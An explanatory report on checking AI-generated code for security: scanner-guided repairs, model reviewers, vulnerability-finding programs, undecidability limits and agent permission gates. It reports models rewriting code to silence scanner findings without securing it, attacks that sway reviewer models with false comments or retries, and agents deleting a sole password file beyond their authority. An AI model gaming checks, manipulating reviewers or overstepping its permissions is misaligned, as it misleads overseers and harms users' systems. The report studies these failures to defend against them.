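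Human developers tend to ignore false alarms, which leaves the code as it was. A model that acts on every finding can cause an outage by changing code that worked. The mistake may go unnoticed for a while, because the application still works when a developer tries it from inside the container.

The models did not always remove behavior that a scanner flagged. Another Semgrep rule flags programs that fetch a web address supplied by the user, which many RiskyPy tasks ask for. DeepSeek kept this behavior in 39 of 73 cases, so a team can't rely on a model to keep flagged behavior that the task requires.

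Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing findings that conflict with the task or the deployment before the model receives them. For containers, a team could switch off the rule about outside connections and control access with a firewall instead. They also suggest requiring the model to either fix the code or explain from the task description why the flagged behavior is necessary. This is a sensible idea, but they did not test it, and a model could write a persuasive explanation for insecure code.

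A simpler precaution is to run the functional tests again after each repair. A test that contacts the server from outside the container would have caught the problem at once, and the agent could have restored the setting. The study's methods included no such test between the repair and the final result.

### Fewer findings without better security

Suppose a team wants to know whether Steering works and measures it with the scanner. It would be delighted with the results on RiskyPy, even for the models that didn't benefit:

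| Model | Working, with no findings | Working and secure according to the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% |

The larger Qwen model produced more than twice as many working programs without findings, but the share that were working and secure fell slightly. Other methods showed the same pattern. Steering, Comment and two versions of FDSP were each tried with three models. The share of working programs without findings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that the independent judge considered working and secure rose significantly in only 2, both with DeepSeek.

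The gap has two main causes. Between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs on RiskyPy were already secure, so removing the finding improved the scanner's score without making the program more secure. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases on RiskyPy, the model changed the flagged code but the program remained insecure, either because the same weakness remained in a form that the rule didn't match or because the program had another flaw.

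This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or programs aim for it. A scanner's findings are useful evidence about security as long as nobody is trying to make them disappear. If a model rewrites code until the scanner reports nothing, the clean result is mostly evidence that the model removed the findings, rather than that the code is secure.

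The problem affects anyone who uses one scanner both to guide repairs and to report the results. For example, GitHub's repair agent reruns CodeQL after each fix, so a chart of falling CodeQL findings would exaggerate how much safer the code had become. Veracode's tests don't give models the scanner's findings, so their scores don't have this bias, but they would if an AI developer trained its models to pass the same scanner or ran the scanner's repair tool before the test. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-range model combined with the company's scanner does better than a top model without verification. If the same scanner was used for that comparison, the combination would score better almost automatically.

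A second scanner helps less than it might seem. Bandit and Semgrep have similar rules for eval, pickle, shell=True and XML parsing, and their findings rose and fell together on RiskyPy. A better check uses a different kind of evidence, such as security tests that the model hasn't seen or exploits against the running program. This takes more work, but a team can do it each month on a random sample of programs, including some that the scanners didn't flag.

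### How far the results apply

Lunghi and colleagues studied only single-file Python programs. They used Bandit and Semgrep without adapting the rules to the tasks, and none of the three models was among the strongest available. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted the models, and only six did so ten or more times for any one model, so the study provides little evidence about the other rules.

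CodeQL's wider analysis might have found more, but it is too slow to run after every line, so it could only have checked finished programs. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which both Semgrep's and CodeQL's results on generated code often differed from experts' judgments. More thorough analysis therefore doesn't remove the problem, though that work doesn't show whether CodeQL would have missed as much on SecEvalPlus. It probably would have missed any authorization flaws there, as it did in the export function.

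Exploit tests by Pourleyli and colleagues support the same conclusion, as they confirmed weaknesses in files that Bandit and Semgrep had passed. That study also used Python and the same two scanners, so it doesn't show what would happen with other tools or languages.

Expert reviewers are also an imperfect standard. To check RiskyPy's judge, two software engineers with 7 and 8 years of experience independently labeled 50 programs as secure or insecure. They agreed on only 33 (66%). One considered 30 programs secure and the other 17. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 47%, so 66% is modest.

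The language model agreed with each engineer slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other, and it matched 28 of the 33 labels they agreed on. Its verdicts are therefore about as good as one engineer's, but small differences on RiskyPy deserve little weight. The results on SecEvalPlus and BaxBench come from tests and exploits, so they don't have this weakness.

The study did not test agents, which is a more serious limit for current practice. An agent can run a program after changing it, read the error and try again, so it might repair many of the programs that the models in this study left broken. It could also read the project's configuration and see that the server runs in a container. But an agent whose only goal is to pass a check also has more ways to make a finding disappear.

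Two other studies suggest it may be better to tell a model about security before it writes the code. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes BRACE, which has a language model analyze the risks of a task and uses the analysis to guide the code. On BaxBench, BRACE gave the best balance of security and function in all three languages tested, though slightly fewer applications worked. The choice of risks mattered. In a separate test with a small Qwen model, 94.4% of C++ programs were safe with BRACE's guidance, compared with 14.1% when the model was warned about randomly chosen weaknesses.

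*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tried something similar with agents, giving them relevant security requirements from a database. The results depend on what one counts:

| | Secure share of working applications | Working and secure, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 65% → 86% | 17 → 18 |
| Agent, FastAPI framework | 70% → 83% | 16 → 15 |
| Agent, Flask framework | 75% → 84% | 18 → 16 |

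A larger share of the working applications were secure, but fewer applications worked, so the number that were both working and secure hardly changed. Twenty-eight applications per run are too few to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate loss. The share of working applications that are secure is a misleading measure of success, because a method can raise it by breaking applications that would have been insecure.

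## Can a language model do the checking?

Neither Bandit nor CodeQL reported that anyone could download the salary report through the export function, because their rules don't describe who may read which file. A language model can sometimes infer this from documentation that reserves salaries for managers, or from every other page calling may_read before sending a file, and point out that the export page doesn't check permission. It can also use information from outside the flagged line to dismiss a false alarm, such as a warning that a server accepts outside connections when it needs to. But if neither the documentation nor the code shows who may read a file, the model has to guess.

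Developers use models as checkers in three main ways:

| Arrangement | What the model receives | What it returns | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before a run | Generated code and security guidelines | Approval, or a reason to block | Harmful code runs, or harmless code doesn't |
| Triage of scanner findings | A finding and the code around it | "Real" or "false alarm" | Nobody looks at a real flaw |
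| Search followed by a test | A file or a whole project | Suspected flaws to test | An overlooked flaw never gets a test |

KodeAgent has a language model review code before it runs. The model receives a list of prohibitions, such as reading environment variables or leaving the workspace folder, and returns a verdict with a short explanation. In the pipeline of Pourleyli and colleagues, one agent searched for possible flaws and another tested them by attacking them, which protects against false alarms.

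### Sorting a scanner's findings

Triage has the longest record of measurements. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models prioritized warnings with 69% to 81% accuracy, and inspected thousands of them with 81% precision and 95% recall. Newer studies show how much such figures depend on the method and the mix of findings.

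Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, used 433 alarms from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese internet company. Tencent's reviewers had already judged 105 of them to be real bugs and 328 to be false. With Claude Opus 4, three of the methods gave these results:

| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26% | 83% |
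| Prompt with examples | 72% | 74% |
| LLM4PFA | 94% | 88% |

LLM4PFA uses static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would reach the suspected bug, and a language model then judges whether they can all be true at once. Checking an alarm took about 17 seconds and cost about 12 cents, while a person needs 10 to 20 minutes. LLM4PFA also dismissed about 13 of the 105 real bugs, and with the other three models tested it dismissed 14% to 25% of them. Du and colleagues suggest that the method could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of manual review, which is reasonable if a person still looks at the alarms the model dismissed. The alarms concerned null pointers, array limits and division by zero, so the study provides little evidence about missing permission checks.

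Accuracy alone can be misleading here. LineVul, an older detection model in the same study, classified every alarm as false and was still 76% accurate.

Agents did much worse on a benchmark with fewer real flaws. *SastBench* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) mixed 299 published vulnerabilities with 2,438 Semgrep findings that were probably false. The top-ranked agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, dismissed about 125 of the real vulnerabilities (58% recall), and five out of six findings that it kept were false (17% precision). The models date from 2025, and each agent had only one run. Feiglin and Dar labeled the Semgrep findings by a rule of thumb, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct answers.

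*VulnSAGE* (2026) describes a more successful system in which program analysis checks the premises behind the model's verdict. On 187 labeled reports, it rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. Nearly half of those reports were real, which is unusual. If the error rates stayed the same, its precision would depend on the share of real defects as follows:

| Share of reports that are real | Share of kept reports that are real |
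|---|---|
| 48%, as in the test | 91% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 10% |

The middle row is closer to Tencent's experience, where over 90% of alarms were false. A test after triage helps most when real defects are rare. *VulnSAGE* took 45,440 alerts from popular C and C++ projects and reproduced 104 defects by running the programs.

A team can also correct the scanner's rules instead of repeatedly asking a model about the same false alarm. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports that refined rules removed 81.8% of the false alarms the researchers had reviewed. Across the whole dataset, the refined rules removed only 15.8% of the reported paths and locations, and still reported 7 of 8 real flaws. A corrected rule gives the same result every time, but it often depends on the details of one project.

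Dismissals also become outdated. According to *Sifting the Noise* (2026), about half of the instructions developers add to silence warnings no longer silence anything because the code has changed, and these instructions may later hide a real vulnerability. A model's dismissal of a finding should therefore expire when the surrounding code changes.

### Flaws that earlier reviews had missed

Language models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities they find on CyberGym, an academic benchmark, rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

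In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws. The company also scans open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) lists vulnerabilities found through this work in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel, all of which experts have examined for decades. daily.dev mentions a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. These cases show that a model can find flaws that many careful reviewers missed, but they don't show what share of the remaining flaws it finds.

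On November 2, 2026, the program's public dashboard gave these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about one in six of the 37,966. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of all the candidates are vulnerabilities that need repair.

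### Why so few fixes followed

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, analyzed Anthropic's ledger, the public list of individual findings behind the dashboard (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The ledger marked 217 findings as fixed, and another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but weren't marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the dashboard's count of 629 patches includes fixes that the ledger doesn't mark. The share of reported flaws with a fix is therefore about 4% by the ledger's count and 12% by the dashboard's.

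Both counts are low, and new findings are outpacing fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Fixes take time, so some of this gap may close.

People are the bottleneck both in confirming that a finding is real and in fixing the flaw, which a maintainer has to do without breaking the software. Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". In October it introduced OSS Scanner, which sends projects that ask for them reports that no person has reviewed. Maintainers get the information sooner, but have to sort out the false alarms themselves.

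Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how much work that can be. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Results from one project can't refute the 94.2% figure, but they are a good reason not to apply it to reports nobody has reviewed.

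Models also tend to exaggerate severity. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, reviewers in May confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 findings rated high or critical, but agreed with the rating for only 1,094. A gate that blocks code whenever a model rates a finding critical would therefore block more code than its developers intended.

Having a model write the repairs doesn't remove the bottleneck yet. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). Few patches closed every known route of attack without changing the software's behavior. Some passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

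Code written by an agent is easier to repair in one respect, because the agent can revise it before anyone depends on it. But if the model reviewing it raises thirty concerns about a pull request, a person may still have to settle them. The team can reduce this work by sending people only the findings that come with a reproducible demonstration and keeping the rest for occasional checks.

### Different verdicts on the same code

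A conventional scanner gives the same result whenever it scans the same file with the same rules, but a language model may not. A common remedy is to run the model several times. Du and colleagues ran each query three times and used the majority verdict, and Pourleyli and colleagues also used repeated runs.

Voting helps only with flaws that the model usually recognizes. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model detects one flaw in 80% of runs and another in 40%, and raises a false alarm on harmless code in 10%. If the runs are independent, the chance of an alarm is:

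| | One run | Majority of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw the model usually recognizes | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Flaw the model usually misses | 40% | 35% | 78% |
| Harmless code | 10% | 3% | 27% |

Majority voting slightly lowers the chance of catching the harder flaw. Blocking the code after any objection catches far more flaws, but would also block over a quarter of harmless scripts.

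Retries favor the attacker. If the agent can resubmit a script after each rejection and needs only one approval, even the flaw that the model recognizes 80% of the time has a 67% chance of getting through within five attempts. The gate should therefore record rejections and send repeated attempts to a person. It can't rely on exact text to identify repeats, because the agent can rename a variable and resubmit the script.

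### Claims that sway the reviewer

A reviewing model reads comments as well as code. The export function might include a comment that another part of the server already checks permissions. An attacker could have planted the comment, or it could have been true when written and since become outdated. If the model relies on the comment, it won't flag the missing check.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models respond to true and false claims from a static analyzer. They used 916 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with its repaired version. Some of the false claims were that a vulnerable function contained the necessary check, and others were that a repaired function lacked it. Reading the function was enough to disprove either claim.

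The two kinds of false claim had different effects. DeepSeek's chat model detected 64% of the vulnerable functions when given a false assurance, and 75% when given true notes about the same operations. Several other models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. A false alarm didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the first four configurations tested. It helped the DeepSeek model, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions instead of 67%. The model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

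Notes that were true improved accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance. A team therefore gains little by telling the reviewer that another tool considers the code safe, and may lose a lot if the tool is wrong. In earlier work that Liu and Gao cite, just labeling a function as safe or vulnerable influenced all eight models tested. It is better to show the reviewer a scanner's alarms but not its clean results.

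Telling the reviewer to be skeptical didn't reliably help. Checking each claim in a separate request and then showing the reviewer which claims were false recovered 12 points for one model. For another, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

The evidence on deliberate manipulation is mixed. Liu and Gao cite a study in which attackers repeatedly refined the description of a pull request and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. They also cite a test with 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. The attackers' chance to refine their text in the first study may explain part of the difference.

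Another study they cite found that separating code from comments the model can't verify works better than telling it to distrust them. In Python, this takes one line, because the syntax tree leaves comments out:

```python
code_for_review = ast.unparse(ast.parse(code))
```

The reviewer also loses honest explanations this way, and text can still reach it through variable names and quoted strings. KodeAgent acknowledges that persuasive wording can fool its reviewer, and uses a pattern detector as a backup. Persuasion doesn't affect the detector, but it can find only the patterns its developers gave it.

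### Reviewers that share the writer's blind spots

The flaws in generated code are mostly ones that the writing model failed to recognize or avoid. A reviewer from the same model family was probably trained on much of the same data, so it may miss them too. A team that measures the reviewer's recall on code written by people could therefore overestimate its recall on code written by a related model.

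When a model reviews its own code, it can notice some mistakes that it made while concentrating on the task. For example, another language model judged DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs to be more secure after DeepSeek revised them without a scanner, although the judge may have made some of the same mistakes as DeepSeek.

Using a reviewing model from another company is a sensible precaution, but its errors may still overlap with the writer's. Liu and Gao found the tendency to trust false assurances in models from four vendors, although its strength varied. This finding doesn't show how often a writer and a reviewer miss the same flaw. A team can measure this by having a reviewer from the writer's company and one from another company examine generated programs that an exploit test has shown to be insecure, then counting the flaws that only the outside model catches.

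### PandasAI's model-based checker

PandasAI's maintainers added a model-based checker after it was shown that attackers could write prompts that got code past the library's sanitizer. The checker, called the Advanced Security Agent, uses a language model to judge whether the generated code is safe. It could recognize a harmful operation written in a form that a list of forbidden names doesn't cover.

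NVIDIA considers the checker a useful extra layer but still open to bypasses, because generated code is so difficult to constrain. NVIDIA gives no measured failure rate, but the concern is well founded. An attacker who can influence the generated code can also influence what the checker reads, for example by asking for code with a reassuring explanation beside it.

A team that uses the checker should therefore also turn on PandasAI's sandbox. Otherwise, a single wrong verdict may give an attacker access to the application's files and passwords.

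## What can no automated check decide?

Better scanners and models would catch more of the flaws described so far, but no checker could answer every question about a program. No method can work out what every program will eventually do, and some questions depend on facts that aren't in the code, such as what the user wanted or what a file will contain when the program downloads it tomorrow.

### Why no analyzer is right about every program

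Suppose an agent writes this script, whose last line deletes a company's old reports:

```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
delete_reports()
```

The loop tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and ends only if it finds an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. If it is true, the loop never ends and the reports are safe. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so a trial run would show nothing wrong. But a checker would have to prove the conjecture to justify a verdict of "safe". Pérez-Acle (2026) uses a similar program as an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*.

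The same trick works with any computation. If a dangerous call comes after it, the program reaches the call only if the computation ends. A checker that could always tell whether the call is reached could therefore also tell whether any computation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The reason fits in three lines. Suppose is_safe could tell whether any given function will delete the reports:

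```python
def contrary():
    if is_safe(contrary):
        delete_reports()
```

If is_safe returns "yes", the function deletes the reports, so the checker has missed a danger. If is_safe returns "no", the function does nothing, so the checker has raised a false alarm. If is_safe never returns, the checker gives no verdict.

Rice's theorem, proved in 1951, extends this to every question about a program's behavior, except those with the same answer for all programs. An analyzer for a full programming language must therefore miss some dangerous programs, flag some harmless ones or leave some undecided. A language model used as a reviewer has the same limit, because it is a program too. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) adds that if a model can produce any text, a filter that blocks every harmful program also blocks infinitely many harmless ones.

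Real computers have limited time and memory, which makes the question answerable in principle. A checker can run the program until the program reaches its time limit and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right needs about as long as the full run. Memory limits help even less in practice, because a program with just 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, can be in about 2 × 10^90 different states.

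### Why analyzers are still useful

The theorem shows that an analyzer makes mistakes on some programs, but not how often those mistakes occur. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine and ran each for a limited number of steps. A limit of 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe programs, depending on their length, while a limit of 128 steps missed none. But when Pérez-Acle wrote a program like `contrary` to defeat each of eight checkers, only the checker that used the whole time limit judged its program correctly.

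Random instructions are a poor model of what agents write, so the percentages don't apply to agents' code. The contrast probably does, because an attacker might deliberately write code that is hard for the scanner to analyze, whereas a programmer who makes a mistake isn't trying to.

Checkers can also do well on problems that are unsolvable in general. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) reports that leading models came close to specialized analyzers at predicting whether benchmark programs end. The models were much worse at producing valid proofs, and they did worse on longer programs.

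Bandit and Semgrep overlooked many insecure programs because they had no rule for the flaw. Developers can add rules or use other kinds of evidence, so Rice's theorem does not excuse most of the misses measured on generated code.

### The word eval and the behavior of eval

A parser can always determine whether a script contains a call to eval by name, because it only has to search the script's syntax tree, which is finite. But a script can also behave as if it used eval, by treating text as instructions. By Rice's theorem, no automated check can decide this for every script, because it depends on the script's behavior and not only its text.

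The calculator that replaced eval earlier shows the difference. It reads text and does the arithmetic it describes, without calling eval. Someone could add variables and loops until it became a complete interpreter, and text from a web page could then control the script even though the word "eval" appeared nowhere in it. An automated check can enforce a ban on eval because the ban covers only that function, though its purpose is to stop outside text from controlling the script. The ban is still useful, since few ordinary scripts contain a homemade interpreter and a reviewer would have reason to question one.

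A sandbox also avoids the need to predict what a script will do. No analyzer can always predict whether a script will open a network connection, but a monitor that intercepts every attempt can block exactly the forbidden ones. Amer and colleagues prove this for any specified set of actions that the monitor can observe and stop. The monitor doesn't help when the harm lies in the content of an action. Writing a file is an ordinary action, but if the file is a program, deciding whether that program is harmful again requires predicting what code will do.

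### Gaps that analyzers leave on purpose

An analysis is sound if its results cover everything the program could do. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of deliberately leaves out some of that behavior.

A sound analyzer must treat unknown text passed to eval as if it could do anything, so it would warn about almost everything that follows, and tracking so many possibilities could make it too slow to use. A practical analyzer may therefore treat eval as doing nothing, unless it can work out the text in advance. Livshits and colleagues, who use eval as one of their main examples, call such tools "soundy" because they cover most of the language thoroughly but ignore a few features by design.

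These features are common in real programs. Few large JavaScript programs avoid eval completely, according to Livshits and colleagues. Java programs can use reflection to look up their own classes and functions by name while they run. Many analyzers ignore reflection, so they can miss much of a program. Livshits and colleagues accept such gaps as a reasonable compromise, but want researchers to state them clearly and measure their effects.

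A statement of which language features a scanner ignores would help a team with an automated gate, because the team could reject every script that uses one of those features or send it to a person. For example, if an analyzer treats eval as doing nothing, this causes no errors when it analyzes a script that contains no eval.

An article in Communications of the ACM argues that false alarms are generally less damaging than missed errors when a tool has to compromise between the two. This is sensible when a developer reads the alarms, but less clear when an agent acts on them automatically, given how often models broke working servers to satisfy a mistaken Semgrep rule.

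### Guarantees from a smaller language

A gate can offer much stronger guarantees if it can reject any program it can't prove safe. Linux does this with eBPF, a system for running small add-on programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A bug there can crash the whole machine, so a verifier must prove that each program is safe before the kernel runs it. The verifier follows every path through the program and rejects the program if this takes too long.

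As a result, some safe programs are rejected. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes a test program with a loop of 350,000 iterations on a path that could never run. The standard verifier followed the loop anyway, exceeded its limit of one million instructions and rejected the program.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, found 72 changes in popular eBPF projects where developers had reworked safe programs just so that the verifier would accept them. The most common solution was to split or simplify the program, and one cache that should have needed two programs ended up as seven. The error messages often don't help much, because they show the instruction where the verifier stopped, while the actual cause lies earlier (*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*,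 2026). This makes a rejected program harder to repair for an agent as well as for a developer.

Jia and colleagues explain that even eBPF's strict checks are meant to stop programming errors from crashing the kernel, not to stop a malicious author.

The TACIT system uses Scala's safe mode for agents' scripts, which can still express any computation. The compiler can't predict everything a script will do, so it enforces a stricter rule about which permissions each piece of code could use, and this rejects some scripts that would never have leaked anything. Odersky and colleagues also had to ban features that could hide a permission from the compiler, including reflection and unchecked type conversions. Scripts can call only library functions that are themselves considered safe.

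*LACUNA* (2026) describes a similar system. Its compiler accepts generated code that reads a file using a permission it has received, but rejects code that returns a file reader, because the reader would carry the permission outside the place where it was granted.

These restrictions are easier to accept for an agent with a narrow job. Pérez-Acle points out that a gate needs only a checkable category that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, rather than a way to classify every program. For an agent that writes arbitrary software, any such category will exclude programs that somebody wants.

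### Information that the check does not have

An analyzer with unlimited time would still lack some of the facts it needs:

| What is missing | Harmless example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Content that arrives during the run | template = download_template() | Pin the expected version |
| The other steps | cp salaries.pdf outbox/ | Check the sequence of steps |
| Later changes to files or packages | python report.py | Run exactly the bytes that were checked |
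| How the interpreter reads the text | {"copies": 1, "copies": 500} | Use one shared parser |

Pinning means recording a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and refusing any download that doesn't match it. Lockfiles do this for packages. Pinning works well for a report template, which should stay the same until someone reviews a new version. A script that needs today's exchange rates can't pin them. It should accept only numbers, so unexpected content can cause a wrong price but can't introduce new code.

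Copying the salary report to a folder named outbox is harmless if the folder stays on the computer, but it becomes a leak if a later command sends out everything in the folder. Odersky and colleagues describe the same problem, in which an agent reads a secret in one permitted step and sends it in another. To catch this, a checker has to keep a record of earlier steps, as Tether does by tracking where data came from.

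It is difficult to decide which combinations of tool calls matter. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had a language model read the descriptions of an agent's tools and label risky pairs, in which one call reads something and a later call relies on it being unchanged. A monitor then checked for those pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Lilienthal and Hong attribute these low rates mainly to the monitor using only the tool descriptions, without the user's request or the plan. The study used GPT-4o, so a newer model might label the pairs better, but it would still lack that context.

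Claude Code handles combinations of commands in two ways. Its permission rules split a chain of commands into parts, which is the right way to find a forbidden command. Its automatic mode uses a language model as a classifier to approve or block actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier treats the whole chain as one action. If the agent wrote a script earlier and now tries to run it, the classifier judges the script's contents too.

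### When files change after the check

A scanner may approve report.py at ten o'clock, and the agent may edit the file before running it at five past. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For a single file, the solution is to read it once and use the same bytes for both purposes:

```python
source = open("report.py", "rb").read()
scan(source)
run_in_sandbox(source)
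```

If the program scanned the file and then passed only its name to the sandbox, the sandbox would open the file separately and might get a different version from the one scanned.

Most real tasks involve more than one file. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) examined the history of 20 public projects in which an approved file, such as a deployment workflow, leads to other files that are also read during the run. Of the 542 commits (saved sets of changes) that altered any of these files, 296 left the approved file unchanged. In one demonstration, an edit to another file gave a deployed service permission to write to a storage area. In another, a one-line change reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Both edits passed a check of the approved file.

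Hossen chose projects where an approved file depends on others, and three of those projects account for 203 of the 296 commits, so the share could be quite different in other projects. The demonstrations don't depend on that share.

The safest solution is to approve a complete commit and run exactly that version. Any later edit requires a new approval. This doesn't suit a standing permission, such as one that lets an agent deploy whenever the tests pass. Hossen suggests tying such a permission to every file the run reads, which would have required a new approval after about one commit in ten.

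An agent shouldn't be the only source for that list of files. Hossen ran Codex and Claude Code a total of 16 times with the same project and prompt, having them record which files a deployment depended on. They produced five different lists, and in two runs the list left out every file that defined what would be deployed. Hossen recommends that the gate compute the digests itself and take the list from the deployment tool or a reviewed file in the project.

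Another approach is to shorten the gap between tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of calls into single operations, which reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. This makes an accidental change during the gap much less likely, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may still succeed.

A program can also act before the check is complete. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111. When someone started Claude Code in an untrusted folder, it could run the project's code before they had answered whether they trusted the project.

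### Two readings of the same text

The setting in the table, {"copies": 1, "copies": 500}, gives the number of copies twice. Python's JSON parser keeps the last value, while another parser may keep the first. If a gate allows at most 10 copies and its parser keeps the first value, the gate approves the setting, and a printing program written in Python then prints 500 copies.

The gate can prevent this by parsing the text once and passing on the result instead of the original. For Python code, it can compile the same syntax tree that it checked. In TACIT, the Scala compiler likewise both checks a script and prepares it to run. The eBPF verifier checks the low-level instructions that the kernel receives, so a misleading translation from the source code can't get past it. If the checker and the program can't share a parser, the gate should reject text that the two might read differently, such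 as a setting with a repeated name.

### What the command is for

Suppose an agent proposes this command:

```bash
rm -r reports/2024
```

An agent's command to delete a folder may be exactly what the user asked for, or it may destroy the only copy of last year's accounts. The command is the same in both cases, so no analysis of the code, however powerful, can distinguish them.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were trash. Another file looked like an old backup but held the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the agents deleted it. Nobody had attacked the agents, and the request seemed to call for deleting the file.

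In matched scenarios, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did so in 17.1% of cases when Qu and colleagues removed only that part of the prompt. People rarely describe the limits of a task in such detail, so the higher figure is probably closer to normal use. The agent's design also mattered. With the same model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across agents, and it was lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

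A gate can also compare each action with the user's request. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project). The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Claude Code's automatic mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be permanent. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve.

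In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually identified the danger but treated a loosely related request as permission. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the pull request's history. The 17% is a rough estimate because there were only 52 cases. This kind of mistake is hard to avoid when the user's words are ambiguous.

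An automated check can decide some cases if it has more information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier now receives information about whether code is going to a public or a private project, because the same upload can be routine or a leak. The classifier also receives a list of what has changed before a command that could discard unsaved work.

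The gate could ask the user, who knows best what they want. But people often approve requests without reading them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval request contained an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. The danger was also obvious, so we can learn little from the test about cases where only the user knows the answer.

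A program can enforce a permission rule without knowing why the agent wants to do something, because the team decides in advance which actions to allow. For example, a team could let the agent delete anything in the build folder, which the next build recreates, and require approval for deletions anywhere else. Claude Code's automatic mode also has "hard denies" for actions it is designed never to approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets outside the organization.

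Such a rule interrupts a user who has just asked the agent to delete the 2024 reports, and it lets the agent empty the build folder even if a colleague has left the only copy of a presentation there. A good statement of the task can prevent the interruption, but it can't save the presentation if the user didn't know about it either, so the team also needs a backup.
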